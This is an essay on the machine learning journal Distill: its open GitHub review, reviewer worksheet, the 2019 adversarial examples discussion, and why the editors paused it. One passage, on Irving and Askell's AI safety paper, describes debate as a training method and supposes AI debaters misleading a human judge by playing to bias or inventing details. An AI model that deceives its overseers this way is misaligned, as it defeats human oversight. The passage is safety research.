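# Distill's open peer review and its criteria for explanatory research

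## What Distill was and how its review worked

Distill was an online, peer-reviewed journal of machine learning, the part of computer science in which programs learn from data. It published explanations of existing ideas alongside new research, usually as web pages with interactive diagrams, and it made the reviews of its published articles public. Shan Carter and Chris Olah, both then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, launched it in March 2017 in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. It stayed small, with only 32 entries in its list of publications. Two of those are notices from the editors, and two more are "threads" that each gather a series of articles.

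The list is still varied. It includes Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works*, an interactive account of a standard technique for training models, and a guide to the pitfalls of t-SNE, a popular way of drawing high-dimensional data on a flat page. It also includes many articles on interpretability, which tries to explain what goes on inside a neural network. Distill invited submissions of research, exposition, commentary, and resources such as datasets and tools. It set no word limit, but the editors warned authors that a good article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate.

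Four Distill articles came out in 2016, before the journal formally launched on 20 March 2017, so the index in ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* runs from 2016 to 2021. On 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year pause, which they said they might extend indefinitely, in the essay *Distill Hiatus*, Distill (2021). They stopped taking new submissions but let papers already under review continue, and two introductions to graph neural networks came out after the announcement. The pause has since become indefinite.

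### Research debt and the case for a journal

Two days after the launch, Olah and Carter (2017) described in *Research Debt* the problem they wanted the journal to address. They compared learning a research field to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller. Researchers tend to regard the climb as a rite of passage, but Olah and Carter thought much of it was avoidable. Programmers take on technical debt when they use a shortcut that saves time now but creates more work later. Research debt builds up in a similar way when researchers publish a young idea and leave it poorly explained and only half digested.

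The essay has a small cost model behind it. Suppose N researchers are all trying to understand each other. Each writes up their own ideas once but has to read everyone else's, so the effort per person looks like

$$a + bN,$$

where a is the energy a person spends on explaining and b is the effort it takes to understand one colleague's work. A writer can lower b for the readers by spending more on a. Because the size of the group multiplies only b, careful explanation pays off more as a field grows. If b stays high, people protect themselves by specialising, and the field fragments. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, by the essay's count, and one second saved for each of 100,000 people comes to about 28 hours.

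Under the model, a research community should want good explanations, but an individual has no reason to write one, because the writer puts in all of the effort a and the readers get the benefit. Olah and Carter considered why so few researchers did this work. They thought perverse incentives, such as wanting one's results to look difficult, were real but secondary, and they did not think researchers disliked the work. They thought researchers lacked support: a career path, places to learn, role models and, most fundamentally, recognition that explaining is a research contribution. They argued this from their own experience and offered no survey or other data.

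Distill was meant to give this work academic recognition. In *Distill*, the launch announcement on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) wrote that without a venue many significant contributions did not count as "real academic contributions". The editors later described the journal as an adapter between traditional and online publishing that would put an interactive web page into a form universities already rewarded. Distill therefore had an ISSN, gave its articles DOIs (the permanent identifiers that scholarly publishers use) and appeared in Google Scholar. It also refused work substantially similar to something published elsewhere, partly because the editors did not want anyone to mistake a Distill article for the blog post accompanying a "real" paper. By 2021, the editors no longer believed in the adapter model.

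### The path of a submission

Distill reviewed its earliest articles informally, with no official policy. The review process described here dates from August 2018, when the editors also ended a policy of mentoring authors through their drafts.

An author built the complete article as a web page with Distill's template and stored it in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss code. A repository preserves every saved version of its files and has an issue tracker, where people report problems and others reply in threads. The author could keep the repository private as long as the reviewers had access. The author then wrote to the editors to start the process.

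An editor first judged whether the submission seemed to be a fit, which took roughly one to four weeks. Distill considered only complete articles and assessed them as they stood. If the editor accepted the article for review, external reviewers assessed it over about one to three months. Both estimates were loose because much depended on how quickly the authors responded. The policy set no fixed number of reviewers. The editor chose them for the perspectives the article seemed to need, and they used Distill's reviewer worksheet, a form with eleven scored questions.

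All reviewing and editing took place in GitHub issues. The issues therefore served as the review record, and nobody had to compile one afterwards. On publication, the editors made the repository public and moved it into Distill's GitHub account for preservation. In their August 2018 update, the editors (Distill, 2018) used Goh's momentum article as their example. Readers could follow its early development, read the exchange between author and reviewers, and see what had changed since publication.

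Review then continued with no end date. Anyone could open an issue on a published article, and Distill's moderators would moderate the discussion. If the author didn't respond to a significant problem, the policy said it "may" appear in the article's margin, so the journal could choose whether to display it. This sanction is unusual. In most journals, a critic of a published paper has to write a separate letter or paper, which readers of the original may never see. In 2018 the editors reported mostly milder interventions, with readers fixing typos, making more thorough editing passes and sometimes starting a discussion with the author.

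### What was open and what stayed closed

"Open peer review" can mean several things. At Distill, it meant that the review reports on every published article were public. Reviewers could sign their reports or stay anonymous, a choice not mentioned in the submission policy. Authors could keep their repository private throughout the review, in which case outside readers had no chance to intervene before the editor decided.

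For unpublished submissions, the author alone decided whether anyone else would see the reviews. This is considerate of authors, who might otherwise hesitate to submit risky work, but it limits what an outsider can learn from the archive. The reviews that Distill released automatically all concern published articles. They can show what reviewers asked for and how authors responded, but not how good an article had to be for the editors to accept it, which criterion a typical rejected paper failed, or whether a published article with the same weakness was treated more leniently. Many reviews are probably missing, since the policy warned that "many articles have to be rejected", including good ones that other venues might take.

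Distill sometimes published editorials, commentary and invited pieces without peer review, and promised to mark them clearly.

### Editors who were also authors

Few people both did machine learning research and wanted to make interactive explanations of it, and several of them ran Distill. Olah or Carter is an author of 13 of the 30 entries on the journal's list, leaving out the two editorial notices. Distill therefore needed a rule for handling its own editors' work more than most journals do.

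Distill barred editors from taking part in the review of any paper they had authored or could not judge objectively. The remaining editors then chose an acting editor for that article from the relevant research community, someone without close ties to the authors. The review log recorded that an acting editor had been used and who it was, and both facts became public if the article was published. Editors without an outright conflict still had to disclose any prior relationships with authors during the review.

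Before August 2018, Distill found such stand-ins through its steering committee, and the editors thanked one member, Ian Goodfellow, for his patience with the requests. They changed the procedure because the situation kept recurring. Under the new rule, an article's author no longer made the decision on it, and readers could see who did. But the author's fellow editors still chose the acting editor.

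### The 2019 discussion article

In 2019 Distill tried a different kind of open review, on a paper it had not published and was not considering for publication. The paper was about adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a trained classifier get them wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced them to the data, whereas researchers had tended to treat them as defects of the model. They argued that photographs contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that help predict what a picture shows. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use those patterns, and an attacker can flip them with a tiny change.

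Their definitions make this precise for a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if a correlation of at least some γ > 0 survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

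$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

The disputed features are useful but not robust.

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image imperceptibly until an ordinary model put it in a chosen false class, then relabelled it to match. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat", which would look wrong to a person. They trained a new model on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. The new model scored 63.3 percent when they chose the false classes at random, and 43.7 percent when they used a fixed rule, such as turning every dog into a cat. Normal training gives 95.3 percent and guessing gives 10. The fixed rule is the harder test because the visible content of each picture is consistently paired with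 the wrong label. Since the model still did better than guessing, the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs and help to classify them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* appeared on 6 May 2019 and drew a great deal of argument. Following an old suggestion from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, Distill's editors organised a discussion article, in which invited researchers comment on an important paper and its authors reply. Some of the invited researchers were already working on the result, and others were experts in the subject. Olah edited the exchange, and every party could respond before the final version came out on 6 August. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) lists its twelve participants alphabetically, six who wrote the original paper and six who commented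 on it.

The six comments responded to the finding in different ways. Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks considered it a special case of models' known reliance on superficial correlations, and wanted the field to study robustness more broadly. Reiichiro Nakano found that robust models were better at style transfer, which repaints one picture in the manner of another. Eric Wallace showed that a model can also learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled data, including another model's mistakes. Goh wrote two comments, one on what non-robust features might look like in simple linear models and one on a possible flaw in the main experiment. Preetum Nakkiran built a counterexample. Goh and Nakkiran had both started out sceptical, and both independently reproduced the experiment with the relabelled images; no attempt at replication failed.

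The possible flaw was leakage. While altering an image towards "cat", an attacker might add a faint trace of ordinary, robust cat features, and the new model might be learning from those. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a simple linear classifier on the altered images using ten provably robust features. With randomly chosen false classes, it scored 23.5 percent on real photographs, so some leakage had occurred. With the fixed rule, it scored 6.81 percent, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that readers should treat the random-class result with caution and that the fixed-rule result was better supported. Goh compared the 23.5 percent with a total of 88, but this seems to be an error, because 88 matches the original paper's score on a different image collection and its score for CIFAR-10 is 63.3. Leakage could therefore account for a larger share of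 the random-class result than Goh suggested, but the fixed-rule result is unaffected.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, asked whether an adversarial example could exist without any useful feature. The standard attack repeatedly makes small changes to an image so that the target model favours the false class. Nakkiran added the requirement that ten other models, trained separately on the same task, still classify the image correctly. This should remove any pattern the models share and leave only the quirks of the one under attack. He ran the test under two limits on the size of the alteration, L∞, which caps the change to any single pixel value, and L2, which caps the total change. Under both, he altered every image toward the next class in the list and relabelled it as that class.

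| Attack | Also fools a freshly trained model | New model's accuracy on real photographs, true labels | New model's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the target model about 99 percent of the time but almost never fooled another model. A model trained on them learned the false labels, as one would naively expect, and nothing useful about real photographs. He also trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with some noise in the pixels and a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could solve this problem very robustly, but once the network had memorised the wrong labels, a tiny change to an image could change its answer. He concluded that both bugs and features exist,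 and that which one a researcher finds depends on the method of attack.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) kept their main thesis but clarified its limits by listing two "non-claims". They had not meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone produces them. They maintained that fixing bugs will not be enough while models keep using fragile but useful features. They called Goh's leakage concern valid and said it was one of their reasons for building the fixed-rule dataset. Wallace had suggested that the new model might merely be copying the old one through its labels. They replied that Nakkiran's images also carried the old model's labels, yet nothing useful transferred.

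Their reply to Nakkiran does not address his objection that their definition of a non-robust feature is "vacuous" because, under it, every possible dataset has such features. In reply to Goh, who had made a milder point about the same definition, they conceded that it admits cases they had not intended but argued that the experiments rule those cases out.

Ilyas and colleagues posted a revision of the paper in response to the discussion on 12 August, six days after it came out. They added one footnote on Nakkiran's counterexample and another on Goh's leakage measurement, and conceded that the definition was loose. They kept the title, which had caused a fair part of the misunderstanding.

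Conventional review of the same paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), left a much less detailed public record in at least one respect. The summary judgement from NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted it, is a single paragraph that praises the paper's merits and originality and urges the authors to follow the reviewers' suggestions. The comparison is a little unfair, since such a summary exists to justify a decision and nobody expects it to contain experiments. But Distill's version may have worked because commenters didn't have to reach a decision. They got a citable publication under their own names, and some spent weeks running experiments for it. Attracting them also took an unusually prominent paper whose code and data were already public.

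The dispute continued after the discussion. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether the non-robust features are really useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still relies on a separate category, "adversarial bugs", for examples that exploit one model's blind spots.

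## What reviewers were asked to judge

Reviewers of an ordinary submission filled in a worksheet, while the researchers who commented on the adversarial examples paper could write about whatever they thought mattered. Distill wrote the worksheet with comments from the community, to try to turn the idea of a good Distill article into questions, and stopped revising it at version 0.3. It has a part for each of the journal's three criteria: advancing the dialogue, outstanding communication, and scientific correctness and integrity. Reviewers gave eleven scores from 1 to 5, with no description of what separates a 3 from a 4, and could add comments on the communication and the science.

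Distill's reviewer worksheet has no overall rating and no question about whether to publish the article, whereas review forms at large machine learning conferences usually include an overall rating that also serves as a recommendation. Distill's editors also recommended that authors use the worksheet to assess their own drafts before submitting.

### Advancing the dialogue

Reviewers first named the types of contribution an article made. They gave no score for this, but most of what was unusual about the journal was the range of work it counted as a contribution. Besides new research results, Distill counted better or different explanations, conceptual progress, social impact, and new interfaces or "tools for thought", such as a notation or an interactive diagram that makes an idea easier to think with. In its publishing policy, Distill also mentioned new perspectives on known results and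 commentary on public policy.

A contribution didn't have to be novel in the usual sense. Momentum, the subject of Goh's article, is a method from the 1960s, and a better explanation of it could be an article's whole contribution. None of the eleven scores is for novelty. A reviewer who thought someone had already made the same point equally well would have had to raise this under significance or citations.

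The editors did not see this as a lower standard. In their 2018 update, they called the best explanations "interfaces to ideas" and rejected the view that explanation is polish added to an idea. Their example was Goh's article, for which Goh built an interactive diagram of momentum in terms of eigenvalues, which here measure how sharply the problem curves in different directions. Building it exposed gaps in Goh's understanding, because momentum flattened the range of eigenvalues in surprising ways. This is a good argument against a sharp line between explaining and discovering, but it rests on a single case, chosen by editors who already believed the conclusion.

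This criterion has one score, for significance, which reviewers were to judge relative to the article's length. Distill wanted short articles with a narrow but valuable scope, and a reviewer who compared a brief note directly with a long study would almost always rate the note lower. The policy, however, required every article to "significantly advance" the research community's dialogue, with no allowance for length. An excellent short article could score well on the worksheet and still leave an editor unsure whether it met this requirement.

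### Outstanding communication

Three of the five communication scores are for craft. Reviewers judged whether the article was focused and well organised, whether the writing was good and free of needless jargon, and whether the diagrams and interfaces were well made. For diagrams, the worksheet refers to a Distill style guide that is still described as "forthcoming" in the frozen version, so reviewers had to rely on their own taste. This is a little awkward, since the editors had said that most researchers lacked the design skills to write a Distill article, and the reviewers were mostly researchers.

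Reviewers separately score the impact of an article's diagrams, interfaces or tools for thought, based on whether they give the reader a new visual way of thinking, a useful abstraction, a better notation or a good analogy. A rough sketch can do that, while an elegant chart of a model's accuracy may add nothing to the numbers. This score overlaps with the one for significance, so an article whose main contribution is an interface gets credit under both. A new theorem with ordinary diagrams gets credit only for significance.

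The last communication score is for readability, given the difficulty of the topic. The reviewer had to estimate the effort of understanding the article, which is b in Olah and Carter's cost model, and then decide how much of that effort the subject made unavoidable. Experts are well placed to judge how much is unavoidable, but they are less suited to estimating the total because they can no longer easily tell where a newcomer would get lost. An editor could address this by choosing a reviewer from outside the subject, but Distill had no rule requiring one.

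Reviewers did not score interactivity separately. The policy said that good articles would use interactive media "often, but not always", and an essay without any could in principle get full marks.

### Correctness and integrity

The worksheet introduces its last five scores with the physicist Richard Feynman's description of scientific integrity as "a kind of leaning over backwards". He meant that scientists should make an extra effort to report anything that might count against their own results.

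Reviewers first judged how well the article's claims were supported, including whether the authors had designed their experiments well and interpreted them fairly. Distill also welcomed "thoughtful conjecture" if it was clearly presented as conjecture. Authors who expect reviewers to punish every unsupported sentence tend to cut their speculation or word it as a finding. Distill let them label it as speculation instead, which is useful in a young field where much of what an experienced researcher believes is still a hunch. The policy also required an article's high-level description to match its results. Correct results don't ensure this, as Ilyas and colleagues found when readers took their title to mean more than their experiments showed.

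The next score is for how critically the article evaluates its limitations, and reviewers are also asked how easily a lay person would understand them. Few journals of technical research ask this. Distill had a practical reason to, because tens of thousands of people read its articles, and readers who cannot follow the method are especially likely to take the headline at face value. But the two questions share one score, so a paper with a thorough but impenetrable account of its weaknesses might get a 2 from one reviewer and a 4 from another, and nobody could tell why from the score alone.

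Reviewers also scored how easy it would be to replicate or falsify the results. Distill gave precise explanation, interactive diagrams, open source code and notebooks as examples of what would help. Notebooks are documents that let a reader edit and run the code in a browser. The editors used the term "active reproducibility" for making a result convenient to reproduce as well as technically possible. By August 2018, more than 6,000 readers had opened the notebooks, about 3 percent of those who had viewed the articles containing them. Reviewers did not have to attempt a replication, whereas Goh and Nakkiran reran the central experiment for the 2019 discussion.

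The two remaining scores are for citing relevant work, where a narrow scope was acceptable if the authors made it clear, and for intellectual honesty and "scientific hygiene", considering all factors. The honesty score is the closest to a general verdict, but it doesn't measure whether an article is important.

### Combining the scores

Distill gave the eleven scores no weights and set no pass mark, so an editor had to decide how far clarity could make up for a modest contribution. How the editor combines the scores can easily change the result, for example when one submission explains an important finding badly and another, equally sound, explains a minor one beautifully.

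| | Important, badly explained | Minor, beautifully explained |
|---|---|---|
| Significance (one score) | 5 | 2 |
| Communication (five scores) | 2 each | 5 each |
| Correctness and integrity (five scores) | 4 each | 4 each |
| Sum of all eleven scores | 35 | 47 |
| Average, with the three criteria weighted equally | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| At least 3 required on every criterion | Fails | Fails |

Adding up the scores puts the minor article well ahead, because five of the eleven scores are for communication and only one is for significance. If each criterion counts equally, the two articles tie. If each criterion has a minimum, the editor rejects both. The policy's wording fits this last method best, since every article "must" advance the dialogue and Distill held itself to an "extremely high standard" for communication. But Distill never put a number on either requirement. The scores could help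 an editor see where reviewers disagreed, but the decision still required judgement.

### Activation atlases against the worksheet

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) presented a way to map what a layer of an image classifier responds to. The article is a good test of the criteria because its main product is a picture. Two of the five authors, Carter and Olah, were editors of the journal. Arvind Satyanarayan, who had joined the editorial team in 2018, had given feedback on the work. Phillip Isola, a computer vision researcher, served as acting editor. Three reviewers wrote reports. Two were anonymous, and the third was David Bau, whose own research on visualising networks is cited in the article. The assessment below independently applies the worksheet to the published article and does not summarise those reports.

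The network in question is InceptionV1, which won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet competition. It sorts photographs into classes such as "fireboat" and "grey whale". An image passes through a series of layers, and each layer contains many units, called neurons, that produce a number for each small patch of the image. Together, the numbers for one patch form its activation vector. A vector of 512 numbers means nothing to a person, so Carter and colleagues used feature visualization to turn it back into a picture. A program repeatedly adjusts an image so that the network's response h lines up with a chosen vector v, by maximising

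$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^n}.$$

This is the dot product of h and v multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between them. The extra factor gives more weight to matching the direction of v and less to producing a large response.

To map a whole layer, Carter and colleagues ran a million photographs through the network and kept the activation vector of one random patch from each. They used UMAP, an alternative to t-SNE, to place similar vectors near each other on a flat page. They then drew a grid over the page, averaged the vectors in each cell and made a picture from each average. Finally, they labelled each cell with the class it most supported, using the estimate

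$$h \cdot \nabla_h\, \text{logit}_c,$$

where logit_c is the network's raw score for class c. The gradient gives the rate at which that score rises as each neuron's activation increases. On the resulting map of a middle layer, animal heads give way to fur, then to legs and feet, bare ground, beaches and open water.

Distill's broad view of what counts as a contribution helps the article on significance. The article combined two existing techniques, and Carter and colleagues were open about this. Andrej Karpathy had arranged photographs by their activations in 2014, and Olah and others had made pictures from individual activation vectors. The combination gave researchers a new interface to an entire layer, which is a contribution in its own right under the worksheet's criteria. How significant it was is harder to judge. The authors conceded that atlases were "inadequate" for helping researchers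 improve their models, partly because researchers could learn little from comparing the atlases of two slightly different models.

The communication scores should be high, especially for the impact of the diagrams. The map is overwhelming at first, as the authors acknowledged, but they guide the reader through it region by region. They also show that a middle layer has separate areas for windows, cranes and water, which all contribute to "fireboat".

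The support for the claims is more mixed. The best evidence comes from testing whether a person could use an atlas to predict the network's mistakes. In a comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like the stitching on a baseball. The network seemed to use the same feature for red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. The authors pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer became "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the answer became "baseball".

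One photograph proves little, so the researchers tested sets of ten patches, each set on 1,000 photographs of the original class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 40% of images, and in about 50% when the researchers could choose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image. They also tested patches of random noise to check that the real ones weren't working merely by covering part of the whale.

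The noise patches are a sensible control, but they do not show that anyone needed the atlas to find patches that work. One of the other patches put noodles on a frying pan to make the network label it "wok", and many people could have guessed that without an atlas. A stronger test would have compared these patches with ones suggested by people who had never seen an atlas. The photographs also came from the training set, so the network had already learned from them. The paper acknowledges that only one model was tested, that many comparisons yield no working patch, and that patches optimised by computer are far more reliable. The result supports the claim that an atlas can help a person find exploitable confusions. It is weaker support for the idea that the pictures faithfully show what the network has learned, and other researchers later tested feature visualization more directly.

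The article explains its limitations well. Its introduction states that an atlas can show only activations that occur in the sampled photographs. A later section warns that the map depends on hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before running the method. UMAP and t-SNE can produce different layouts, and a badly chosen grid can hide important features in the averages. The authors compare choosing a grid to choosing the width of the bars in a histogram, which many lay readers would understand. Fewer would follow the passage on how an atlas loses the "compositional structure" of activations, the way each vector combines the responses of many neurons.

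Carter and colleagues admit in the technical notes that they also tried standard clustering algorithms, which group similar vectors without first flattening them onto a page. They rejected these because the resulting pictures were "subjectively worse and less interpretable". That is a reasonable way to design an interface, but the admission is more serious than its place in the notes suggests. If researchers choose a method partly because its pictures are easy to interpret, that ease is poor evidence that the network itself is so orderly. A reviewer could fairly give the paper high marks for disclosing the choice and lower marks for how well its evidence supports its conclusions.

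Replication raises a similar difficulty. The authors provided notebooks with reference code, including one where readers could compare classes and search for their own patches. An atlas took between a few minutes and several hours to compute. But another team could follow every step with slightly different settings and get a map that looked different, and it isn't obvious whether that would count as a failure. The patch test's prediction is much easier to falsify, since the network's classification either changes or stays the same.

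### A paper with no systematic experiment

Two weeks before the atlas article, Distill published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), which the worksheet suits less well. Irving and Askell argued that researchers who want to train AI systems on human judgements need to find out how good those judgements are. They wrote of their proposal, "We do not claim novelty".

Irving and Askell's main example is debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that telling the truth is the most convincing strategy, but that depends on the judge. A careful judge might use the exchange to spot a mistake, while a biased one might reward whichever system appeals to that bias. In 2019, AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so they proposed that people play all three parts, which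 would let social scientists study the judges without waiting for the technology.

Irving and Askell had tried this only informally. In one game, two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won. But Irving and Askell distrusted the result, because a judge could beat the liar by demanding as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and an AI system might have no trouble inventing details at that speed. In a debate between experts on theoretical computer science, the lay judge picked the liar after misunderstanding the question. They let judges ask questions throughout the next debate, and every judge identified the honest expert. They published the transcript as an illustration and warned readers not to treat it as real data.

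"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" would fail if judged as an experimental paper, but it could meet Distill's first criterion through its conceptual progress or possible social impact. Irving and Askell turned a vague concern about human bias into the answerable question of whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. They also listed nine properties of a good experimental task and admitted that some conflict. For instance, the experimenters must know the true answer, while the false one must remain plausible to the judge. In a companion post on OpenAI's website, they wrote that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists for it.

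The integrity questions are easier for such a paper than they may look. The authors stated their central claim about debate as a hypothesis, called their model of good and bad judges "only intuition", and gave a whole section to reasons why the experiments might mislead, all of which is exemplary by the worksheet's standards. They also reported almost no results, so a reviewer had very little to fault. The replication question hardly applies, although somebody could run the proposed experiments and find that honest debaters lose. Nearly all the difficulty of deciding on such a paper is therefore in the single score for significance.

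## Why the editors stopped

Few researchers could meet the worksheet's standard for writing and diagrams without help. Authors often spent the 100 hours or more that the editors had warned them about. In the journal's first years, the editors also worked with authors on structure, prose and diagrams, unpaid and on top of their jobs as researchers. In their 2018 update, the editors said this mentorship could take 20 to 80 hours per article.

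The journal had published 12 papers by then. If all of them had needed that much help, the editors would have spent between 240 and 960 hours on them, or 6 to 24 weeks of full-time work. This estimate excludes any submissions they mentored and then rejected.

### The 2018 update and its remedy

Twelve Distill papers had drawn more than a million unique readers and 2.9 million views. They had been cited 23 times each on average, according to Google Scholar. The editors noted that this citation average would put Distill in the top 2 percent of journals indexed by Journal Citation Reports, a standard source of journal rankings. They called the comparison "somewhat unfair", because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish mostly influential papers. Google Scholar also counts citations from preprints and theses, which Journal Citation Reports mostly leaves out, and one or two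 popular papers can raise the average when there are only twelve. The figures show that people read and used the articles, but not whether publishing them in a journal mattered, which the editors came to doubt.

The editors were far over capacity. They also had what they called "paralyzing dual roles", because they helped authors improve their articles and then had to decide whether to accept them. Some authors got slow, indecisive reviews as a result. The Distill Prize, an award for explanations of machine learning, had also stalled. Its 59 entries included lecture series many hours long, which the editors had no good way to assess. They blamed part of the delay on their own perfectionism.

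The editors responded by ending the mentorship policy. They planned to look for ways to help authors that didn't take tens of hours each, recruit more editors, and expand slowly into other disciplines. They kept the same standard and were content for Distill to remain a small "bespoke" journal, although they worried that their expectations might lead authors to hold back early results.

When the editors ended the policy, they kept the standard that had made their help necessary. Unless authors learned to do the extra work themselves, the editors would have to reject more articles or keep helping unofficially. They seem to have kept helping, at least in part. In 2021 they wrote that they had generally cut back on mentorship but that each article still took significant work.

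Sam Greydanus described writing for Distill in a 2020 blog post, *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*. His Distill article of the same title explains how a program that learns by trial and error can estimate the reward to expect from a given situation. Greydanus reread a standard textbook, watched a lecture course, and threw away his whole draft a couple of times. He estimated that the writing and the review each took about twice as long as for a conference paper. He imagined explaining his results to a smart undergraduate, rather than to one of his professors as he did for conference papers.

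Greydanus found the process painful at times but recommended it. The editors had spent a lot of time teaching him, and Olah became his coauthor on the article. His article was accepted, so his account doesn't cover the experience of authors who put in similar effort and were turned down. Eighteen months later, Greydanus helped Olah, Nick Cammarata and Janelle Tam draft the essay that announced the hiatus.

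### The case in the hiatus essay

In the essay, the Distill editors explain why they had given up on using the journal to help web articles earn academic credit. After four years, they thought that publishing in a journal like theirs made little difference to most institutions, because the more liberal ones took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and the more conservative ones weren't persuaded even when such a journal had published it.

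They also thought they had misjudged what was holding authors back. Distill had given people a venue, but an article still took an enormous amount of work and an unusual combination of scientific and design skills. A venue supplies neither. The editors believed that Distill had nevertheless done a lot of good, and Distill's own list of how it had done so has four items:

- mentorship of authors and potential authors
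- the Distill template, which many people used for articles published elsewhere
- excellent articles by individuals involved in the journal
- encouragement and community for authors

None of the four obviously requires a journal, and the editors argued that running Distill as a journal made some of them harder. Mentorship was the clearest case. It works best early in a project, between people with similar interests, and with no more authors than the mentor can manage. A journal's editors receive whatever is submitted, often after the author has settled the article's basic structure. Editors who did help from early on sometimes contributed enough to deserve co-authorship, and authors offered it, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently.

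Critics saw articles by Distill's editors as a sign that the journal existed to promote the people who ran it. Bringing in acting editors did not remove this suspicion. The editors replied that the pool of possible authors was small, and that some editors had joined only after publishing in the journal. Still, because of this criticism, they avoided publishing several of their own articles that they thought readers would have valued.

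The review process had become the kind of thing the editors had set out to replace. They had imagined quick reviews with editors deeply involved, but by 2021 they were tired and reviews were slow. They were no longer sure the reviews were worth authors' time. They also worried that running Distill half-heartedly might discourage someone else from starting a better journal, and that people who cited it as a model for journals were copying something its own editors no longer believed in.

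Several volunteers had burned out, and the editors thought the journal's design was partly to blame. Its goals conflicted, and some were unachievable. Early on, the editors spent 50 hours or more on an article, which was comparable to writing a short article of their own, but readers couldn't see that work, and the editors never settled how much help they owed an author. When they could no longer run Distill themselves, they considered handing it to other people but chose to end it instead, because they wanted to preserve its "weird and idiosyncratic vision".

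### How far the reasons carry

All of this rests on the editors' experience. They had read the submissions and talked to the authors, so they were well placed to know how the journal worked, but they could see much less of how hiring committees later judged an author's publications. The essay has no survey of institutions, no count of submissions and rejections, and no comparison between authors who published in Distill and authors who put similar articles on their own websites.

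The claim about institutions is the least secure. Dividing them into liberal and conservative leaves out any that were undecided, and those are the ones a journal could have influenced. Thirty or so articles in five years may also have been too few to change anyone's hiring habits. And if liberal institutions did come to respect interactive articles, Distill may have been one of the reasons. Even if the editors are right that a journal's name made little difference by 2021, it may have mattered earlier.

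The claim about effort and skill is easier to believe, because it fits everything the editors and authors reported about hours. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025), an essay for the Topos Institute, gives much the same diagnosis, that each article needed a subject specialist, a web developer and an expert in visualization. Oderinwale also thought Distill had failed to make its methods easy enough to copy, and proposed reusable diagrams that an author could embed in a new article and cite. Someone writing another explanation of t-SNE would then not have to rebuild the interactive parts. That might considerably reduce the effort for standard topics, but it would help much less with an article like the one on activation atlases, where the new diagram was the contribution.

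Oderinwale also gave academic incentives more weight than the editors did. Academics are often too busy for work that doesn't advance their careers, so a journal like Distill would draw mainly on people outside universities. Both explanations can be true, because a hundred hours of work is reasonable for someone who gets credit for it but too much for someone who doesn't. Olah and Carter's 2017 model implied the same.

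The list of where the value came from also has a weakness. Mentorship and community don't need a journal in principle, but people may have found them through the journal. Greydanus had admired Distill since it began, and he came to work with its editors by writing for it. A group of researchers who offered to improve strangers' diagrams without publishing the results might have attracted fewer people willing to delete a draft twice.

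Some of the editors' problems were specific to Distill. Few journals expect editors to redesign figures, and a journal in a large field can find editors who rarely submit to it. The conflict between mentoring authors and judging their work is more common. Any reviewer who gives detailed advice and then recommends rejection feels some of it, but at most journals the advice takes hours rather than weeks.

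The Distill editors' complaints about ordinary peer review apply almost everywhere. Authors have the most at stake in a review but little control over it, while editors and reviewers have no strong reason to hurry, and reviewers have too many papers to read. The editors doubted that this system was good at catching errors, and they thought it wasteful to review every paper equally when most have an audience of a few specialists. They preferred to concentrate reviewers on important or disputed papers, and cited as evidence the effort that researchers had put into the 2019 discussion article. But one famous paper is weak evidence for a general rule, and someone would still have to decide which papers deserved the attention.

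### Paid editors

Volunteers may have been the wrong people to run such a journal. Distill's editors fitted it around other jobs, and the essay doesn't discuss paying anyone. Two full-time editors could each spend 800 hours a year on mentorship, about half of their working time. Even at 80 hours per article, the top of the 2018 estimate, they could help with 20 articles a year. Distill published about 30 in total. Two editors could also split the conflicting roles, with one helping the author and the other making the decision.

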